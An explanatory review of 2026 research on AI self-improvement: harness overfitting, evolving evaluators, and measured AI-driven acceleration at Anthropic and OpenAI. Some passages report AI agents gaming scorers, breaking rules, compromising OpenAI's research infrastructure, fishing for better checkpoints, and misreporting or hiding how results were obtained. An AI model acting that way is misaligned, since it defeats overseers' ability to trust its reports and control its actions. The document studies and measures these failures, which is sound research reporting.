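A better search rule helps an agent find more changes that raise its score, including changes that help only on the tasks used to compute that score. Testing the harness on other tasks shows which gains carry over. Some clearly do, since agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents*, as well as AIDE²'s research agent, did better on tests they had not evolved on. It is less clear how much of a typical gain carries over, and whether a better test can keep a search from stalling.

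### How a harness overfits

Overfitting means fitting the selection tasks too closely. Suppose six of an agent's 40 selection tasks involve marking up changes in a contract. The improver adds a page of instructions for marked-up contracts, and all six tasks go from failing to passing, a gain of 15 percentage points. Rerunning the 40 tasks would confirm that the gain wasn't luck, because it is real for those tasks. But the page doesn't help with new work that includes no contracts, and it still takes up space in the context window on every job. Detecting this overfitting requires testing the agent on different tasks.

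A long search makes the problem worse because the improver uses each round's results to choose its next edit, so every round is another chance to fit the quirks of the same tasks.

### Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement

Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind Live-SWE-agent, tried to prevent this in *RRSI* (Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement). Regularisation means limiting complexity so that a system learns general patterns instead of the quirks of its training data. In RRSI, the improver may change any part of the harness, but several rules restrict how it searches.

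The first is a shrinking edit budget. In round t of a run with T rounds, a new version may contain at most

b = b_min + (b_max − b_min) × ½(1 + cos(πt/T))

edits, rounded to a whole number. In the coding experiments b_max was 4, b_min was 1 and T was 20, so a version could combine four edits at the start but only one at the end. Early rounds can therefore try changes that work only together, while later rounds make it clear which edit caused a gain.

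Next, a critic reads the changed code before any testing and rejects edits that contain task names, answers or logic specific to the benchmark. These edits therefore never receive the high scores that would lead later rounds to copy them.

The search still rejects a version that passes the critic if its score falls below the best so far by more than the noise, which Xia and colleagues measured by running the unchanged harness repeatedly. On Terminal-Bench, the noise was three successes in 178 attempts. A version that beats the current one by more than that may use 10% more tokens, plus another 25% for each success gained. One version gained seven successes, so it could use up to 185% more tokens, and the search kept it because it used only 130% more. The search rejected a similar version that gained only three successes and used 26% more tokens.

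Finally, a pruner lists the component types whose recent edits brought no gain, and the improver has instructions to remove them. If progress stalls for three rounds, the search reserves one of the next two versions for a part of the harness it has not yet tried to change.

Xia and colleagues evolved each harness on one benchmark and then ran it unchanged on others:

| Model and type of work | Gain on the selection tasks | Gain elsewhere |
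|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, coding | 14.1 | 2.2 on SWE-bench Verified |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 6.0 | 1.8 on SWE-bench Verified |
| Claude Opus 4.8, engineering design | 4.9 | 4.3 on Frontier-Eng |
| Claude Opus 4.8, legal work | 1.1 | 2.3 on new legal tasks, 3.5 to 4.7 on three tests of other professional work |

In coding, most of the gain on Terminal-Bench did not transfer to SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Verified had less room for improvement, since the starting harness already solved 82.0% of it with Opus, but this explains only part of the gap. Gemini's harness removed 40% of the remaining failures on Terminal-Bench and only 9% on SWE-bench Verified.

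On the legal work, by contrast, gains were larger on unfamiliar tasks than on the selection tasks, where scores started at 89.4% and had little room to rise. Model judges graded the legal work and at least two of the three other professional tests, so the search might have favored harnesses whose output appeals to model judges. That can't explain the engineering gains, because simulators graded those designs. Xia and colleagues also repeated every search with Opus from the beginning, which few groups in this field have done. The two runs differed by at most 1.8 points on any benchmark.

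### What happened without the restraints

For legal work, Xia and colleagues also removed some or all of the rules, and ran four earlier methods from the same starting harness. The last column averages the three tests of other professional work.

| Version | Selection tasks | New legal tasks | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |
| No limits on proposals | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 |
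| No acceptance rules | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 |
| Neither | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |

The unrestrained search gained 3.4 points on the selection tasks and 0.6 on other work, while RRSI gained 1.1 and 3.9 respectively. Anyone choosing by gains on the selection tasks would have picked Meta-Harness and ranked RRSI last among the evolved harnesses.

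The middle column shows a weakness in the usual check for overfitting, which is to test on held-out tasks from the same benchmark. All the evolved harnesses did about equally well on new legal tasks, so that check could not have distinguished them. Evo-Bench's held-out tasks came from the same five benchmarks as its validation tasks, so its gains may also shrink on different kinds of work.

The final harnesses suggest why. Meta-Harness had added a compulsory 730-word working method that began by telling the agent a strict rubric would decide its grade. TTHE had added about 8,500 words of instructions, including roughly 1,000 that applied only to marked-up documents. None of this text contained an answer or a task name, so a simple check for memorised material would not have flagged it. RRSI accepted only four edits from the 32 versions it tested. These edits made the agent recheck its coverage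 before finishing and reread its own file for problems, such as a figure from the sources missing from the output.

It is harder to say which rule made the difference. In the coding run, the critic rejected only one of 38 versions, and that was for a wrong label, not benchmark-specific content, so most of the restraint in that run must have come from the other rules. RRSI's harness also used 2.42 million tokens per attempt, against 1.56 million for the starting harness, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the extra computing accounts for part of the gain. Running the starting harness with the same number of tokens would have shown how large that part was.

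The earlier methods' low scores should also be read with some caution. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), which presents AHE, reports strong generalisation to other tasks and models. AHE was designed for coding agents, so a poor result after evolving on legal work doesn't refute that finding.

A second project that filtered its edits strictly also kept very few. *Veritas* (2026) describes a harness that writes programs to check other agents' work. A mechanical check rejected any edit that named a task or benchmark, and an edit stayed only if it improved agreement with official verdicts on separate validation tasks. The project kept four edits over 32 rounds. These low counts suggest that a large number of accepted edits is poor evidence of progress, although strict rules also discard some good edits.

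### Building an agent for a hidden test

RRSI began with a harness that already worked, but in *The Meta-Agent Challenge*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write a complete agent program for each of five kinds of task. The coding agents had 12 hours for mathematics, science and programming contests, and 24 for software repair and command-line work. They could submit drafts to a service that scored them on development tasks, but the final score came from a hidden set of tasks. As in Evo-Bench, a fixed model attempted the tasks, here either Qwen3-8B or Claude Haiku 4.5.

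The table compares the best average over three runs with the human baseline:

| Type of task | Human baseline | Best agent-built program | Builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 73.3% | 78.3% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Graduate-level science | 59.7% | 57.2% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Programming contests | 55.5% | 55.7% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Software repair | 63.7% | 60.9% | Claude Opus 4.7 |
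| Command-line work | 32.6% | 39.3% | Claude Opus 4.7 |

Only five of the 39 combinations of builder and task beat the human baseline, and only two did so by more than two points. For the first three types of task, the baseline seems to have been weak, just a minimal agent with standard prompts. After twelve hours of work on the science questions, every builder's average score was still below that of a program that took almost no engineering.

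Scores also varied widely between runs. Claude Opus 4.6's three programs for software repair scored 60.0%, 51.2% and 21.6%. A third of the combinations had a standard deviation above 10 points, while no human baseline had one above 5.3. Some programs scored zero because they ran out of time before saving the answers they had found. Studies that report a single search may therefore misrepresent what a model can build.

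How often a builder used the scoring service was only weakly related to its final score. Builders that worked for longer, and waited longer between submissions, tended to do better. These are only correlations, but they fit the idea that carefully designed programs do better on hidden tasks than programs repeatedly adjusted to visible ones.

Lu and colleagues also looked for attempts to game the scorer. An auditing model flagged five of the 117 runs, but the defences prevented all five from gaining any points. When the researchers deliberately gave agents no legitimate way to do the job, seven of eight runs broke the rules. AIDE²'s final version had a reward-hacking rate of 32%, much higher than the five in 117 flagged here, but under a broader definition that did not require breaking a rule.

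The challenge tested models from the first half of 2026, and its results quickly became outdated. Moving from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 raised the average on software repair from 44.3% to 60.9%, and on command-line work from 26.2% to 39.3%. By August, GPT-5.6 Sol was within about a point of human engineers on Evo-Bench, though it started with a working harness.

### Which feedback supports lasting improvement

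Hidden tests work only where something can grade them. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) covers 1,250 papers and ranks the signals that tell a system whether it has improved:

1. Formal verifiers, such as programs that check mathematical proofs, never accept a false result.
2. Execution feedback, from software tests, compilers and benchmarks, is reliable but incomplete, since faulty code can pass every test.
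3. Learned judges, usually other language models, can be wrong, and a system can learn to exploit their mistakes.
4. Self-assessment, such as a model's own confidence, is the cheapest signal and the easiest to fool.

Chen, Wang and Qu find that the strongest demonstrated improvements come from systems near the top of this list, though they call this a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law. AlphaEvolve, which scores programs automatically, is near the top. Systems that write whole research papers depend on weaker signals, and reviewers who inspect the code and data often find that the papers' claims are unsupported.

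The Mirror Loop, one study in the survey, tested the bottom of the ranking by having models from three providers criticise and revise their own work for ten rounds with no outside information. The amount of change in content fell by 55% over the rounds, so the models were increasingly just rewording what they had. A single outside check in the third round increased the amount of change again. Nobody has established how much outside checking is needed over a longer period.

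The pattern may partly reflect how researchers measure improvement. Progress is easier to demonstrate on tasks with a reliable checker, so strong evidence would cluster there even if systems improved just as much on essays or research plans. The top of the ranking also covers the fewest tasks.

A reliable signal doesn't prevent overfitting either. Terminal-Bench uses real tests, so a pass means the agent did what the tests require. Yet most of RRSI's coding gain failed to carry over to SWE-bench, because a correct verdict on one task doesn't show how the agent will do on another. Even a perfect proof checker guarantees only that each accepted proof is valid, and a harness could still be good at only one type of theorem.

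Some systems can detect this problem themselves. The survey describes A-Evolve-Training, which ran the later training of a 30-billion-parameter model for four rounds without human involvement. Its development score kept reaching new highs while an outside score did not change. The system detected the mismatch, which it could do only because it had a second score that it was not optimising directly. It then began to count a high development score against a candidate. It finished eighth of about 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 against 0.87 for the best human entry.

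### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

Even a sound test stops being useful once every version does well on it. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluator improve along with the agents. The title refers to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep adapting because their competitors do too.

A standard that changed constantly would make scores impossible to compare, so the system divides the search into epochs:

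1. During an epoch, one frozen evaluator grades every agent, for instance by accepting or rejecting the papers they write.
2. Meanwhile, the search breeds rival evaluators and tests them on the anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that a conference accepted or rejected.
3. At the end of the epoch, a rival takes over if it has a higher cautious score on the anchor. In a tie, the current evaluator stays.
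4. After a replacement, the system erases all scores that depended on the old evaluator and grades old agents again when the search returns to them.

The cautious score is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, where S and F count an evaluator's right and wrong verdicts. An evaluator with 9 right out of 10 scores about 0.64, while one with 80 right out of 100 scores about 0.73. The second scores higher despite its lower raw accuracy because 100 verdicts provide more evidence than 10.

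Each epoch is about twice as long as the one before, so regrading old work adds at most twice the number of evaluations in the whole search. If the evaluator could change after every test, the number of added evaluations would grow with the square of the search's length.

Most of the experiments compared the system with *Hyperagents* running under the Huxley-Gödel search rule with a fixed evaluator. In the robot experiment, the Red Queen version added obstacles to the walking task over time instead of replacing an evaluator. On the tasks with obstacles, the score gave less weight to matching a target speed and more to holding a heading.

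| Task | Fixed version | Red Queen version | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 75.0% | 82.1% | 28 held-out software tasks |
| Polyglot | 69.9% | 71.7% | 166 held-out programming exercises |
| Robot rewards | 0.306 | 0.365 | Height reached when jumping, in metres |
| Paper writing | 21.8% | 40.5% | Papers accepted by four AI reviewers |
| Proof writing | 3.73 | 4.33 | Average mark out of 7 on 20 problems |

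The two coding results are small, with differences of two tasks on DeepSWE and three on Polyglot, though on Polyglot the Red Queen version also needed fewer tokens to reach its score. The robot result is the most direct evidence on transfer, because the final test was jumping, as in *Hyperagents*. Although people designed the obstacles, all five searches that used them led to a robot that jumped, compared with three of five without them.

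The paper-writing gain is the largest. It holds at similar cost (38.8%) and when the system's own reviewer is left out of the panel (about 44% for the best writer against 26%). But no person judged the papers, and the strictest reviewer accepted only 5% of them. In proof writing, the Red Queen version did no better than the fixed one until its search had used several times as many tokens. Without the grader that had evolved alongside it, it averaged 4.03, about the same as a hand-built system's 4.08.

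### Whether a rising standard caused the gains

An experiment by Iacob and colleagues shows why a fixed evaluator can be a problem. When they kept the same paper reviewer throughout, it ended up accepting all 75 of the writer's validation papers and could no longer identify a better writer. When they replaced reviewers instead, the reviewers became more accurate on the anchor and the writer did not reach a perfect score.

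The evidence from DeepSWE points to a different conclusion. The search replaced its code reviewer three times before it produced the winning agent, but the reviewers up to that point accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the tests, so they gave the search almost no guidance. Only the last reviewer, introduced after the winning agent, could usefully tell good patches from bad, and it also rejected about two-thirds of the patches that worked.

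The gain may instead have come from giving the agents a second role, reviewing. On DeepSWE, 83% of the accepted code edits changed both roles or something the coder and the reviewer shared, so work on reviewing could also have helped with coding. The difference was only two tasks, so it could also be due to chance.

A control experiment on proofs comes closer to isolating the effect of the rising standard. The prover and grader could evolve in both versions, but in the control, the grader that guided the search stayed fixed. The full system's prover scored 3.60 out of 7 (95% interval 2.55 to 4.67), against 3.05 for the control's (2.11 to 4.04). This favours a changing evaluator, but the intervals overlap heavily, so the result is not conclusive. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) calls the work preliminary and notes that longer searches are needed.

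### Whether the ceiling has gone or moved

The sceptics assume a fixed evaluator, and Schmid would reserve the term recursive self-improvement for systems that strengthen their own evaluators. The Red Queen Gödel Machine meets part of that condition because its search generates new evaluators, but people still choose the anchor that determines which new evaluator takes over.

That limits how many times the evaluator can be replaced. If the system compares evaluators on all N examples in a fixed anchor, each replacement must get at least one more example right than the evaluator before it, so there can be at most N replacements. In practice the limit may come sooner, because the known answers contain errors. If the conference made ten wrong decisions on an anchor of 100 papers, a perfect reviewer would agree with it on 90. A reviewer that judged those 90 correctly but repeated five of the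 conference's mistakes would agree with it on 95, and would replace the perfect reviewer.

*Who evaluates the evaluator* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that fixed answers keep the evaluation from drifting but also limit it to what those answers can measure. The researchers propose adding other goals alongside the fixed answers, and they tried one in paper reviewing. AI reviewers from the fixed version accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. The new system therefore collected the AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them.

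The resulting reviewer was stricter and accepted AI and human papers at similar rates, although the anchor did not distinguish between the two. But its accuracy on the human papers, which had known answers, was 80%, compared with 88% for the best reviewer from the fixed version. The AI-written papers had no known answers, so nobody could check whether it rejected the right ones. People had again decided what counted as an improvement, this time by choosing which papers to treat as mistakes.

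*Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) describes another way to change the standard. After 128 tasks, its system adopted a new verifier that kept every earlier criterion, added two and changed how the scores were combined. Keeping the old criteria makes the system less likely to drop one that is hard to meet, though a new way of combining scores can still reduce that criterion's weight.

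Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, distinguishes two kinds of progress that can raise a score. An agent may find acceptable solutions more often, or the range of tasks on which the verifier can accept a solution may grow. In 36,864 paired runs of a small program-repair agent, showing the agent counterexamples reduced the number of verifier calls but did not extend the range of tasks. Changing the agent's permissions did. By this standard, reaching a similar Polyglot score with fewer tokens is an improvement in search that does not extend the range of tasks.

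The limit on the gains therefore now comes from the examples used to judge the evaluator, rather than from the evaluator itself. This new limit may be much higher. The last DeepSWE reviewer still scored only 0.48 on its anchor, so that search had not exhausted its known answers. To keep raising the limit, people would have to supply new examples as the agents improved. Automatic tests can easily provide many of these for code, but an expert has to read and judge papers and proofs.

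## Does AI-built infrastructure speed up AI laboratories?

Much of the software that trains AI models is easy to check automatically, because both the correctness of its output and its speed can be tested. This makes it a natural target for agents that build tools, and laboratories have used AI to work on it. It is harder to tell whether this speeds up the whole laboratory, because most published figures measure code, hours or test scores.

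### A faster kernel and a slightly shorter training run

Google DeepMind's program-rewriting system AlphaEvolve was an early and unusually clear case. The company's 2025 paper describes how AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel that multiplies large tables of numbers during the training of Google's Gemini models. A chip can't process a whole table at once, so the software splits it into blocks, and the block sizes affect the speed. AlphaEvolve wrote a new rule for choosing them. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with this rule than with the one Google's engineers had written, but Gemini's total training time fell by only 1%.

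A kernel that runs 23% faster needs about 19% less time (1 − 1/1.23). If that cut total training time by 1%, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of it, so eliminating the kernel's runtime entirely would have shortened training by only about 5%. If software efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, as Tadepalli estimates, a 1% saving equals about four days of progress at that rate.

The saving in engineers' time may have mattered more, since AlphaEvolve took days to do what had taken engineers months. It also found a scheduling rule that recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and it simplified a circuit in one of Google's AI chips. These savings are worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but each is a one-time improvement. DeepMind called the gains moderate and said they took months to feed back into a better AlphaEvolve.

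Anthropic gives each of its new models a similar job as a test. The model must make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that these figures don't measure a speed-up of real training, because they depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Google's engineers had already tuned the Gemini kernel, which is probably one reason the gain there was only 23%.

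### What Anthropic's figures count

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" only for AI that builds its own successor fully autonomously, which it says has not happened yet. By this definition, a laboratory could double its pace several times without achieving recursive self-improvement, as long as people still chose the goals.

The article also gives figures for how much of the company's work Claude does. Infobae reported newer figures from a securities filing in October. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic published its estimate of how much work Claude leads.

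| Measure | Result | What it counts | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged into the main codebase | Over 80% by Claude in May 2026 | Lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude | Who chose the goal and reviewed the result |
| Code contributions | Over 90% by Claude in September | Claude's share of the code contributed | The importance of each contribution |
| Code per engineer | 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter, over 45 times in the third | The amount of code contributed each day | Quality, and whether the code was worth writing |
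| Staff survey | 4 times as much output in March | The median estimate of 130 research staff, compared with having no AI | Any independent measurement |
| Work led by Claude | 26% of research and development in August, under 1% in February | Work that Claude led under human supervision, as rated by Anthropic's own models | The effect on the pace of the whole |

If the two figures are comparable, code per engineer grew more than fivefold in a single quarter, but nobody claims that Anthropic's research became five times faster. When code takes less effort to write, people also write code that they wouldn't have bothered with before. In April, for instance, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic counts the fixes among the work that wouldn't have been done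 otherwise, so they made its systems more reliable but didn't take four years off the development of its next model.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if each line is as good as before, eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. The size of the gain depends on the quality of the code. Suppose research output is the square root of the product of useful code and all the other work a researcher does. If the other work stays the same, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. If each line is only a quarter as useful as before, output rises to √2, or about 1.4, times its previous level.

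The survey has a similar weakness, since people find it hard to judge how productive they would be without AI. Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an article from Redwood Research, argues that a literal fourfold gain would require AI to be as useful to the company as having every technical employee think, code and hold meetings four times as fast, which it considers very unlikely. Respondents to METR's (2026) survey on AI use gave a median estimate of a threefold gain in speed, but put the gain in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. The two gains can differ because someone who finishes a report in a third of the time may spend the time saved on less valuable work.

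The 26% estimate is more relevant than the volume of text produced because it concerns who leads the work. Even if Claude finished that 26% instantly but gave no help with the rest, the whole would be only about 1.35 times faster (1/0.74). Claude does help with the rest, so the true gain could be larger. The estimate also depends on Anthropic's models judging how much of the work they lead, and a large piece of work may contribute little to the next model.

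Some of Anthropic's infrastructure work has a clearer connection to the pace of development. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude tested the settings one at a time, found the debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take a person two to three days. Such faults delay everyone who is waiting for the results. But the volume of new code has also made human review a bottleneck. Anthropic has introduced an automated reviewer to take on some of that work, though it found that the reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

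### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

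The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's benchmark index. METR compared how fast the score rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast it rose afterwards.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
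| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR suggests that the figure may be lower with all developers included because Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Which figure is used matters a great deal, because an acceleration of 1.4 times adds less than half as much speed as one of 1.9 times.

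METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this figure substantially uncertain. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace, it would be moving at roughly 1.2 times the old pace without AI's contribution. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it thinks factors besides AI probably played a part in late 2025. The 80% figure also covers AI as a whole. It does not separate the effect of better models, which would speed up research even with last year's tools, from the effect of the tools and test systems that agents have built.

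Public data show less acceleration. Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its own index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. METR's comparison period starts six months earlier, and METR lists an unusually slow historical rate among the reasons the true acceleration could be lower. Unreleased models may explain part of the difference. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the scores of Anthropic's public models could fit a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. Adding the internal models, which outsiders can't test, raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times and made that interpretation hard to defend.

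METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, with the stated aim of protecting confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. This material might not settle the question even if it were public, since METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers are also very uncertain.

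*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't check which obstacles METR considered because its bottleneck analysis is missing. METR also notes that the benchmarks are increasingly saturated and cover well-specified tasks. Its finding about autonomy is less dramatic than its headline estimate. It found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers described "signs of life" that such contributions could come soon.

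Anthropic's motives for giving METR access are hard to judge. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive was calling for slower AI progress. A high estimate of how much AI speeds up its research would help the share sale and support the call for slower progress. But the company was more cautious in public. It said in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version of the same document was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it.

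A factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. The company counts progress as dramatically accelerated when capabilities improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates.

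### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

If models are improving twice as fast, AI must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

Better models come from two sources, more training compute and better software. If each supplied half of past progress and compute keeps growing at the old rate, software's contribution has to triple for total progress to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). Cotra puts this increase at 2 to 3 times, after allowing for doubt about how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

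Better software in turn comes from both research labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Tripling the rate then takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the labour needed over time. Cotra settles on about 10 times the labour, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about 12. A tenfold increase here means that each researcher gets ten days of thinking, reading and coding done in a day, not that each has ten assistants.

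Cotra stresses that the figure could be much too high or much too low. If labour mattered more than computing power, with an exponent of two-thirds instead of a half, tripling the rate of discovery would take only about 5 times the labour. With an exponent of one-third, it would take 27 times. The result depends just as much on the starting estimate. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4 times, software progress would have to rise 1.8-fold and labour only about 3.2-fold. That is below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March, so a modest acceleration is compatible with a large gain for individual researchers. The staff reports aren't enough to determine which estimate is right. METR (2026) raised a similar objection earlier in the year, when it found that a survey of how Anthropic's staff used a previous model provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its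 small sample and the framing of its questions.

### OpenAI's agents and their working hours

OpenAI's account is less ambitious, because it mostly describes the work itself and doesn't estimate overall acceleration. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

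By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. OpenAI calculated agent-workdays by adding up how long its agents ran and dividing by eight hours. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes the ratio as more than three days of research output for each human day, but The Rundown AI points out that running time is not the same as useful research. An agent that makes no progress for eight hours counts the same as one that spends eight hours finding a better way to train a model.

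Spending on agents is very uneven. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices, while the top tenth each used more than $7,000. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that use of its coding agent rose too, but that its computing power also grew a lot, which would allow more experiments in any case.

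Between January and August, OpenAI's researchers increased their use of AI most for writing research and infrastructure code, by about 198,200 output tokens per researcher per day, according to 龙's *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*, a Chinese report on the company's charts. Technical help and review rose by about 158,800 tokens, and launching, monitoring and debugging runs by about 133,100. High-level planning remained a minimal share. Token counts probably exaggerate the gap between planning and the other work, since a program can run to thousands of tokens while a decision to abandon a project takes a sentence. But OpenAI also writes that people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

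Agents have taken over some of the support work. Researchers now ask fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and one team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. Monitoring agents in case they need correcting takes time, so a researcher who supervises four of them saves less than four people's worth of time.

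OpenAI also recorded a case in which agents slowed the laboratory down. On 20 July it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service that runs software environments for training. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, on the latest models it intended to release. In August it added further restrictions after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. The computing power for experiments on Astra-class models fell by another 59.2% the following week, but researchers shifted about 85% of the lost amount to other models. Safety controls can therefore delay the most advanced model even when most of the chips stay in use.

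In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) sorted its measures into inputs (such as agent use), process and outputs. The outputs include lines of code, experiments and the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Code and experiments are steps towards a better model, so of these three only the index measures the models themselves, as in METR's study of Anthropic.

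### Can AI find the ideas as well?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models can do a whole research project on their own. The group gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new method for the later stages of model training. The models had to come up with an idea, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next, all without internet access. For comparison, the researchers used a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

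GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. When results were compared after similar amounts of time, the model achieved 15%, apparently by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model claimed it did.

Both models tried to make their results look better by repeatedly running nearly identical training jobs. Chance differences between runs also produce apparent records among equally good agents, but here the models exploited them on purpose. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Both also presented their methods as newer than they were. A laboratory using such agents would have to check every result, which would take up some of the time the agents had saved.

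Newer models did better, but the human method was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of that method without reporting it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several negative experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas, not just having them, is still a bottleneck. Giving up on a good method too soon is also a failure of judgement, since the code might have needed only one more correction.

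The test is demanding because Epoch AI chose a human idea that had already succeeded, and many human researchers with the same budget might also have found nothing as good. It also covers just one problem. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions instead. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who did the original work rejected both results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on ordinary work at Epoch AI. None met the standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch AI's own index, so high benchmark scores evidently don't measure everything an employer needs.

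One Anthropic result supports the other side. In April 2026, Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score ran from the weak supervisor's performance (0%) to that of the strong model trained on correct answers (100%). Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in around a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. They designed every experiment, although people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it. They also had about ten times as many working hours as two people would have in a normal week. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, so much of the 97% may have been specific to the test.

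Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement directly. It collected 129 moments when a researcher took a wrong turn, gave Claude only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, acted as judge and compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

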